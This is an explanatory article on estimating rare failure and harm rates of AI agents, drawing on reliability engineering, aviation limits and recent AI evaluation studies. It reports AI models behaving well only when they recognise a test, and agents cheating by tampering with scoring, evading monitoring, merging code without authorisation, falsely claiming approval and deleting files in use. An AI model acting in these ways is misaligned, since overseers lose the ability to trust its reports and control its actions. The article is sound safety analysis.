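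All these figures are calculated as if Waymo's record came from one system, although its software has changed many times. Since passing 100 million miles in July 2025, the fleet has averaged about 3.4 million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about a year and a half to collect 275 million miles on one version. Delaying safety fixes for that long could cause more deaths than the evidence would justify.

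Waymo therefore also uses evidence that doesn't depend on mileage. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its software would have done. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the cars avoid common human errors, such as speeding. The simulations can't reveal errors that only the software makes, because records of human crashes don't include them.

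### Three million actions in 30 hours

Software agents seem to avoid the problem, because a developer can easily copy them and run all the copies at once. To show that p is below one in a million, a tester needs three million actions without a failure. One agent taking 100 actions an hour would need nearly three and a half years, but 1,000 copies would need 30 hours.

| Upper bound on p | Clean actions needed | Time with 1,000 copies |
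|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 125 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 34 years |

The same copying also makes the deployment larger. A fleet of 100,000 copies takes ten million actions an hour, so it matches the three-million-action test in its first 18 minutes. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the fleet has a 50% chance of a failure in that time and only about a 1% chance of getting through the first day without one. A bound of one failure per million actions may be enough for one customer, but it is weak evidence for the developer of the whole fleet.

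The three million actions may also provide much less evidence than they seem to. Suppose the tester has 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each and runs every task 30 times. If the agent's success depends mainly on the task, the repeat runs add little information, and the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials than to three million. The rule of three then shows only that the agent fails on fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000. A p of one in a million would mean failing on about one task in 10,000, so the upper limit the test supports is 30 times higher than the tester believes. Zhao likewise warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

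Using a new task for every run removes the repetition, but the actions within each task still share a context. If an agent misreads its instructions, the error can affect everything it does afterwards. The formula for the effective number of votes on a panel gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the evidence. With 100 actions per task and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the three million actions provide about as much evidence as 275,000 independent ones, which gives a bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 92,000.

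A short test with many copies also leaves out the effects of long use. Each copy in the 30-hour test takes only 3,000 actions, so the test covers no agent with months of accumulated memory. Pan and colleagues point out that a persistent agent's later behaviour depends on its stored tasks, permissions and credentials, and on changes it has already made elsewhere. The disk rating based on 1,000 disks that each ran for about four months has the same problem.

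The test tasks also have to resemble real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the test leaves out, and the agent fails on half of those, its true failure probability is at least one in 200, no matter how many actions it completes without failure in the test.

### Errors by the judge

Someone or something also has to decide whether each of the three million actions succeeded. At one minute per action, human reviewers would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so most developers will use a program or another language model instead.

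If the judge misses a fraction v of failures at random, a clean report gives a bound of

3/(n × (1 − v)).

If a judge misses one failure in five, the bound rises by only 25%. A judge that never recognises a certain kind of failure is much more dangerous, because no number of tests will reveal it. For example, a judge might check whether an agent's payment reached the right account but not whether the agent had permission to make it.

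False alarms are easier to handle. If the judge wrongly flags one good action in 10,000, reviewers have 300 cases to check by hand, which is a few days' work.

The tester can estimate the judge's miss rate by giving it actions that are known failures. If the judge catches all 50 of them, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 6%. This holds only for failures similar to those 50, so the tester should include as many kinds of failure as possible.

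### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. The director argues that a model whose goal was wide deployment would try to look well behaved in every evaluation. More tests of the same kind would then do little to distinguish it from a safe model.

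If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99.9% of tests, only 3,000 of the three million clean actions provide evidence about how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate is then one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound.

Testers can make the tests more realistic, or they can observe the model in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. Observing real use also reduces the problem of unrepresentative test tasks, but it exposes people to any failures.

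### Testing the risky cases more often

When failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, a tester can deliberately choose more of the situations in which they are likely, then reweight the results, as with the supplier agent's two kinds of request. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Each test gets a weight:

weight = (how often the case occurs in real use)/(how often it occurs in the test)

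and the estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

Suppose one in 1,000 requests to an agent is to delete files, and the agent gets one in 100 of these wrong. If it makes no other mistakes, p is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 2,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing no failures. If the tester instead makes half of the 2,000 tests deletion requests, about ten will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, which is 1 in 100,000.

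But the upper bound on p is about 300 times the estimate. The other 1,000 tests were ordinary requests, and the lack of failures among them shows only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such requests fail. Since ordinary requests make up 99.9% of real use, the overall p could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Reweighting gives an accurate figure for the dangers that the tester already suspects, but it doesn't rule out others.

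A computer can also search for the risky cases. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes the model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. The best methods, which searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely and reweighted the results, did much better than random sampling. But they depend on the search finding inputs that cause the rare event, and the estimate is often zero when it finds none.

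### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its probability of producing a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. The same query can produce different replies, so one that gets a safe reply once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies, or in some cases calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities.

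A larger set of queries will usually include a worse one. The researchers found that the elicitation probability of the worst query, q, grows in a regular way with the size of the set. If they convert it to the score

−log(−log(q)),

the score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect this pattern.

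In the following example, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of q by two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The developer in this example would probably see no harmful replies in a test of 1,000 queries, with one reply each, but would still have a warning about the full release.

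To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened in sets of up to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. For most of these tests, a "harmful reply" meant one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate.

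When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

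The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment. It can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one, because many small chances add up. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make it choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

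These results support forecasts for deployments about 100 or 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasts for a chatbot that receives billions of messages a day would have to extrapolate much further, and nobody has checked the method at that scale. The experiments also assumed that future queries resemble the tested ones, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The method can detect a danger only if some of the tested queries come at least slightly close to causing it. The measured scores may not reveal a defect that has no effect until a particular phrase appears.

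### Estimating risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output by analysing a model's internal calculations, without finding an input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. No practical amount of sampling would find such an event, but a tester could measure how often each feature is active and multiply the rates. The result would be far too low if the features tended to be active together, so a useful method also has to track how they are related.

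The approach could help assess models that recognise tests. A model that only pretends to be safe would probably mistake a test for real use on some very rare input and act harmfully. Testers might never find that input, but the model's total probability of catastrophe would still be higher than a safe model's, and an accurate estimate would show the difference.

Wu and Hilton tried early versions of this idea on their small language models. One method split the model's internal activity into two parts, treated them as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into more than four billion artificial combinations. The method did better than random sampling but generally worse than searching for risky inputs.

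In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same small models to test a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million chance can be broken into six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's splitting method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe may therefore prefer a less accurate method whose errors are usually overestimates.

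ARC's latest result is from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), who studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The networks were untrained, with randomly chosen weights. Their method uses only the weights to calculate how the average, the spread and more complex properties of the network's activity change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input.

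In a test on rare events, the method had about as much computing power as random sampling would need for 5,695 inputs. With that budget, random sampling is nearly useless for events rarer than about one in 5,695, because it usually finds none. The method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

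*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that this method can't yet handle some of the ways training changes a network. The method starts by assuming that the activity in each layer is close to a bell curve, and training can make specific departures from that curve important. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough for this kind of analysis to match random sampling on one with 432 parameters, while leading models have trillions.

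The approach also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic output, and ARC doesn't yet know how to build one. ARC's director thinks the group has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Developers can't yet use the approach to support decisions about real products.

### Gradual release

If testing before release cannot provide enough evidence, some of it has to come from use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe a careful way to collect it in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. A developer starts with limited use and some initial confidence that the system is safe. Each period without an accident then justifies somewhat more use in the next.

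The initial confidence is essential. With no evidence except the record, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds of a failure whenever the total amount of use doubles. Suppose instead that a developer has good reason to be 90% sure that a version has no dangerous fault. The remaining 10% could be a fault that causes failures at any rate. Taking the worst possible rate gives an upper limit on the chance of a failure in the next stage:

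| Next stage, compared with all earlier use | Chance of failure with no other evidence | Highest chance if 90% sure there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 9% | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 50% | 2.6% |
| Ten times as long | 91% | 7.3% |

The limits in the last column are low because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't appear in the next stage either. The total risk over all stages can still reach 10%. Gradual release, like the trial of system B on ten copies, can reveal a fault while few copies are running, though it doesn't remove the fault.

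The developer has to justify the 90% with other evidence, such as testing and the records of similar systems. After a substantial update, a cautious developer would return to a smaller stage, which is hard when a product changes every few weeks.

Developers can also use evidence other than the number of failures to decide when to expand a deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using their forecast to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This could warn developers before the first harmful reply, although calculating the probabilities for live traffic would take more compute.

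One objection is that the developer saves the cost of a longer test by moving the risk to the public. Early users may not know that they are part of a test, and other people never had a choice. Unlike Waymo passengers, who choose to get into the car, a child crossing in front of a school bus has no say in whether a Waymo drives past.

Waiting can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study that found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument when the existing alternative is dangerous and there is already some evidence that the new system is better. It is much weaker for an office agent that would replace a careful clerk, because delay would cost money but few lives.

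The developer can take back some of the risk by paying for any damage or by having staff approve each action in the early stages. Approval is expensive because it needs many reviewers. At 100 actions an hour, a reviewer who spends 36 seconds on each action can supervise only one copy, so the 30-hour test with 1,000 copies would keep 1,000 reviewers busy throughout.

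## Severity, irreversible harm and setting a limit

A company could save most of the time its staff spend reviewing an agent's actions by requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm. MTBF and failure probability don't help identify those actions, because both count every failure equally, whether the agent misspells a customer's name or deletes the customer database.

### Weighing failures by the harm they do

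The simplest correction is to multiply the chance of a failure by the average harm that a failure does:

expected harm per action = p × S

Here S is the average severity of a failure, in dollars or some other unit. Pan and colleagues use this product as a simple measure of an agent's risk. They add that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

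Suppose a company is choosing between two AI purchasing agents that each take 100 actions an hour. The first makes frequent mistakes that cost $20 each to fix. The second fails a hundredth as often. Of every 100 failures it makes, 99 also cost $20 to fix, but one sends $5 million to the wrong account, and the money can't be recovered.

| | Frequent small failures | Rare failures, a few of them huge |
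|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| MTBF | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Average cost of a failure | $20 | about $50,000 |
| Expected cost of a million actions | $20,000 | about $500,000 |

The agent with the longer MTBF does 25 times as much expected damage, but a trial of a million actions probably wouldn't reveal this. There is a 90% chance that none of the $5 million payments would occur during the trial, in which case the log would show about ten failures and $200 of damage in total. The company would need to run 30 million actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such payment. When severity is heavy-tailed, the average severity in a short log is therefore usually lower than the true average.

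*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints that users posted online about AI agents. It rates 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, which means irreversible or critical harm. If each grade were ten times as bad as the one below it, the 121 severe incidents would account for 61% of all the harm, and the 2,841 negligible or minor ones for less than 8%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a lost project than about a typo, so severe incidents probably make up a smaller share of failures in ordinary use. The collection also has no figure for how much the agents were used, so it gives no basis for estimating how often these failures occur.

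Calculating expected harm requires measuring every kind of harm in a single unit. Many industries don't want to put a price on a death, so they set a separate limit for each class of severity.

### A limit for each class

Aviation has the clearest example. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for manufacturers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effects and gives each class its own limit:

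| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
| Major | Possible injuries, significantly smaller safety margins | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

The limit falls a hundredfold with each more severe class. If the limits are meant to keep expected harm equal across classes, they imply that a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times as bad as a major one. A single MTBF for the whole aircraft could not reflect this difference in severity, because a plane whose reading lights fail every week would have the same MTBF as one whose flight controls fail every week.

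The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour from a goal of fewer than one accident due to system failures in ten million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the total accident rate equally among them.

The FAA also describes the limit as a failure that nobody should expect to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 6% chance of occurring, but 100 such conditions would together cause about six accidents. An AI developer who divides a total risk limit among kinds of failure faces the same problem, and any kind the developer forgets adds uncounted risk.

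The FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic aircraft failure is sufficiently improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. With narrow exceptions, aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers must also control how engineers specify, build and check the design, with more rigour where the possible harm is worse.

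The single-failure rule would suit AI agents well. It might mean, for example, that no single command can destroy both a database and its only backup. An engineer can check this by reading the agent's permissions, without knowing how often the agent issues bad commands.

Refineries and chemical plants use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how it works. Assessors estimate the chance of each accident per year, usually to the nearest power of ten, and place its consequence in a class such as first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability or death. The position on the grid determines the response. A competent oil company may tolerate an orange risk for a while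 as it schedules repairs, but may shut the whole plant over a red one it cannot reduce. The engineer admits that companies try everything else before shutting down, "often including motivated reasoning".

According to the essay, the highest yearly risk that such companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. People accept much more risk in some activities. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and about 1% of crewed launches have failed.

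The limit in a matrix also has to apply to the right unit. The refinery's limit is for one hazard at one plant, and a plant with 200 hazards at the limit would have a death about every 50 years. If a developer applied the same limit to each copy of an agent, a fleet of 100,000 copies could kill ten people a year even if every copy met the limit. The developer should therefore enter each risk in the matrix for the whole deployment.

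### Harms that can happen only once

MTBF has no meaning for a harm that can happen only once, because without a second failure there is no time between failures. Examples are a company's bankruptcy, a laboratory's loss of the only copy of its data and, on a far larger scale, human extinction. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and the other aircraft of that type can fly again, but extinction would leave nobody to investigate.

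A mean time to failure would be misleading here, although an engineer could still calculate one. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day has a mean time to failure of about 2,700 years, which makes it sound unlikely to happen during the deployment. The useful figure is the chance that it happens at any point in the deployment, which is 0.36% over ten years. Engineers have to add separately any chance that the system was dangerous from the start, the kind of risk that Krueger and Shah discussed.

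Whether the example's ten-year risk of 0.36% is acceptable depends on the harm. According to MIRI's essay, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million. The risk in the example is about 1,200 times that limit. Staying within Compton's limit for ten years would require a daily chance below one in 1.2 billion.

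A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when a failure would kill everyone who could consult the record, because anyone able to read it would find no such failure, however high the risk was. When an agent sometimes deletes files, by contrast, its operator can count the deletions, find the cause and check whether a repair worked.

### When averages are enough

Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, offers a test for whether an average is good enough. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour over a long period then matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The condition depends on two quantities: ρ, the most that one decision can cost, and k, the number of decisions the system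 makes before retraining can take effect. The damage in that time is at most

ρ × k

and the stakes are low if this is small compared with everything that could be lost.

Suppose an agent issues 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each, and staff who check them every morning can correct the agent at once. The worst possible day costs $5,000. A large retailer can absorb that loss, so it needs to know only the average cost of the agent's errors. But if the retailer runs 10,000 copies that all share a defect, the worst day costs $50 million. Adding copies or making them faster can turn a low-stakes job into a high-stakes one, even if no single decision becomes more important.

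In a low-stakes setting, Christiano wants the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. Four times as many decisions would then only double the limit on the total shortfall, so the limit on the average loss per decision would keep falling. He cannot prove that neural networks achieve this, but he thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar. He wanted to isolate one part of the alignment problem for research, and he leaves "handling catastrophes" as the other part.

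Operators can use the same two quantities when they design a deployment. A spending cap or a backup lowers ρ, and more frequent checks lower k. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The team loses some time if it can rebuild the file, but a low average failure rate over later deletions would not make up for losing the only copy of a year's research.

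Christiano warns that a situation can be very risky even when every decision is low-stakes. Safeguards could break every large change into thousands of small ones, and the world could still get steadily worse if people did not understand what the AI was doing in each. A more ordinary example is an agent that overpays every supplier by 0.1%. No single payment would alarm anyone, but a company that spends $1 billion a year would lose $1 million. Average failure rates are therefore enough to measure risk only if someone can recognise the individual failures.

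### Numbers for harms without precedent

A developer can use past deletions to estimate the probability that an AI system will delete a file. There are no past cases of an AI system causing human extinction, and some people think that no precise probability of it should be trusted.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the most detailed case for this view. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches arrive at about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because observations of orbits keep narrowing it down even though no such impact has occurred in modern times. For an AI catastrophe, the essay argues, another year without one fits the theory that disaster is coming about as well as the theory that it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

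new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares how strongly the two theories predicted the evidence. If the ratio is always close to one, a person who starts at 50% and a person who starts at 1% will both stay where they are.

New evidence can even widen disagreement. When a model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that governments will finally act. People may also disagree about what counts as the event. If a catastrophe is a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", nobody could ever confirm it by observation, because a recovery might still come later.

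CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, suggests giving a probability as two numbers instead of one. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what CSET calls the Belief in a star is one in six. At most four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is four in six. The gap between the two figures shows how much is unknown, which a single answer of one in three would hide. An assessor could do the same for an agent's tools. If 2 of 100 tools can do serious harm, 78 cannot, and nobody has checked the other 20, the dangerous share is between 2% and 22%.

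Anyone who releases a system has accepted some level of risk, whether or not they write it down. The engineer in MIRI's essay doesn't claim to know the precise chance of extinction, and argues that placing the risk in the right box on the matrix is enough. The essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, 5 to 10%, which is about four orders of magnitude above Compton's limit. The engineer says this comparison is rough because the survey figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year. But an estimate a thousand times lower would still be above the limit.

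The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a probability of extinction is an estimate and a limit is a decision about what risk to accept. The critics are right that the evidence does not determine the estimate. But when a developer writes down a limit and shows how the system meets it, other people can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on and dispute them. They cannot do that if the developer says only that the risk is "acceptably low". The danger is that readers will mistake the developer's conclusion for a measurement.

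*Unprecedented Catastrophes* recommends that people with rival theories agree in advance on observable events that would come before a catastrophe, and on what each event would mean. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources. A developer could set limits on smaller events of this kind, such as an agent obtaining a password it was not given, because these do happen and can be counted.

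### What high-reliability engineering can offer

Aircraft and refineries also have something that AI lacks, which is engineers who understand in detail how they work. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, asks whether their methods can carry over. Byrnes is a safety researcher who used to work at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He describes their method roughly as follows:

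- The engineers know exactly what the device has to do, and in what conditions.
- They have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts.
- They run tests that produce many measurements, and compare these with the predictions to find anything the models left out.
- They build and inspect it with great care, in an organisation that investigates near misses.

In this method, passing a test matters less than matching the predicted result. If a component survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the engineers don't fully understand it. Tests of AI agents rarely include such predictions, so a pass shows only that the agent handled the cases tested.

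Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued that AI safety researchers should adopt the standard practices of other engineering fields, including long specifications with acceptable error tolerances. Byrnes thinks this cannot work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified what he should do about cloud computing, because the business did not exist. Byrnes thinks a list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either, because a capable system would find loopholes in the rules, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it follows their spirit.

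Byrnes nevertheless concludes that something as rigorous is necessary. AGI will have to behave well the first time it has a real opportunity to seize power, just as the solar instrument had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere. He says he does not know how to achieve this, but guesses that the specification would describe the system's motives more than its actions.

His argument also limits what gradual release can show. A small deployment is good evidence about a larger one only if the danger could appear at the smaller size. For example, if someone fears that a large bomb will ignite the atmosphere, exploding one a tenth of the size first does not show that the large one is safe.

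A commenter suggested a more modest use of the same methods, such as making a model 99.99% reliable at a narrow task. Byrnes agreed that this may be possible but distinguished reliability from robustness. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but fail most of the time in cold rain. Another commenter proposed specifying the outcomes to avoid, and the states in which they could occur, instead of everything the system should do. For instance, if lightning would destroy a device, engineers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

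That last suggestion is practical now for an agent with a limited job. A company can list the few things its billing agent must never do and remove the permissions that allow them. Byrnes's objection gets stronger as an agent's job broadens, because the list gets longer and less complete.

### Working a limit backwards

Once a developer has decided how much serious harm is acceptable, it can calculate how low the probability of serious harm per action must be, as aviation did with its accident rate. Suppose it runs a million agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and it accepts an average of one serious harm a year.

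| Step | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count a year's actions | 3.65 × 10^11 actions | The fleet will not grow |
| Allow one serious harm a year | 3 × 10^-12 per action | One a year is acceptable |
| Only one action in 10,000 could do serious harm | 3 × 10^-8 per risky action | The other actions are harmless |
| A safeguard stops 99% of failures | 3 × 10^-6 per risky action | It also stops 99% of the serious ones |

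The last figure means the agent may fail on at most about one risky action in 365,000. This limit is a million times looser than the 3 × 10^-12 per action in the second row, because sorting the actions loosens it by a factor of 10,000 and the safeguard loosens it by another factor of 100. Each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

The number of actions is the easiest assumption to check and the most likely to change. If the fleet takes ten times as many actions next year, every limit in the table must be divided by ten.

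The acceptable number of harms is a value judgement. An average of one harm a year means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year, which may be tolerable for a large financial loss. For a harm that can happen only once, the developer might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, which would lower the last limit from 3 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-10. Allowing only Compton's three in a million per year would lower it to about 8 × 10^-12.

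The share of risky actions is harder to defend than it looks, because the calculation treats the other 9,999 actions in every 10,000 as completely harmless. If each of them had a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing serious harm, they would add about one such harm every three years, and no test could rule out a chance that small. Harm can also come from a series of actions that each look safe, such as reading a password and then posting a log file. Removing permissions supports the assumption that the other actions are harmless better than sorting actions by how dangerous they look.

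The safeguard's 99% may come from tests on ordinary mistakes. If it stops only half of the failures that would do serious harm, the limit for the agent is about 5 × 10^-8, some 50 times stricter. The safeguard could miss that many if it shares a weakness with the agent. If the safeguard is a person, the FAA's advice on flight crews is useful. The agency recommends verifying that the warning appears, that people will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of acting in time. It does not currently consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors.

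The steps also reduce the amount of testing the developer needs. By the rule of three, showing that p is below 3 × 10^-12 would take about 1.1 trillion actions without a serious failure, or three years of the whole fleet's work. Showing that the agent meets the last limit would take about 1.1 million risky actions, which the fleet performs in 11 days. The safeguard needs its own test, in which it stops about 300 realistic serious failures without missing one. An assumption about which actions are risky therefore replaces much of the testing that was impossible.

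### What test rates say about use

The figures that developers and testers now publish are far from such limits. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

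Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. As in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, a low average can hide a high rate in one scenario. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

To compare these rates with the limit, suppose a run takes 100 actions. The million agents then complete ten million runs a day. If they cheat in 0.8% of runs, they would cheat 80,000 times a day, or about 29 million times a year. To keep serious harms to one a year, no more than one cheat in 29 million could do serious harm. The tracker does not measure what share of cheats do serious harm, and most probably do little damage.

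The test rates may also be higher or lower than the rate of cheating in real use. Gray Swan's scenarios probably offer more temptation to cheat than an average office task, but agents might behave better when they recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own evaluations as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records can miss cases.

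Severe failures also occur outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The behaviours, and probably the models, differ from Gray Swan's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

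The rate can also change greatly when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured by testing single agents could therefore be far too low for a team that shares its work.

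Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but nobody has published a way to convert rates of low-stakes cheating into failure rates in those settings. Test rates are more useful for comparing models and for noticing when a new version gets worse. Cheating could also serve as one of the agreed warning signs for larger harms if developers and their critics decided beforehand what a given rise would mean.

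### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. These frameworks generally set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, but they seldom set a limit on the probability of serious harm. xAI's framework of August 2025 did include numerical conditions for release, among them that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. But that rate is measured on test questions, and the number of harmful answers in use would depend on how many people ask.

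The engineer in MIRI's essay knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards. In mature industries, decision-makers routinely see this estimate alongside the original risk and the proposed measures, so they can judge what each measure achieves. The engineer understood that companies keep such figures private because any number would bring bad publicity, but argued that companies owe the public an explanation when the risk falls on everyone.

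Incident reporting could supply some of the missing evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to report the total number of actions, conversations or hours of use over which the incidents occurred.

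Counts of reported incidents will be hard to interpret without data on exposure. If reported incidents rise from 10 to 20 in a year while agents do three times as much work, the rate has fallen by a third, but the public will see only that incidents doubled. For this reason, Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports, and recommend registries that publish the number of systems in use, their task-hours or their tool calls.

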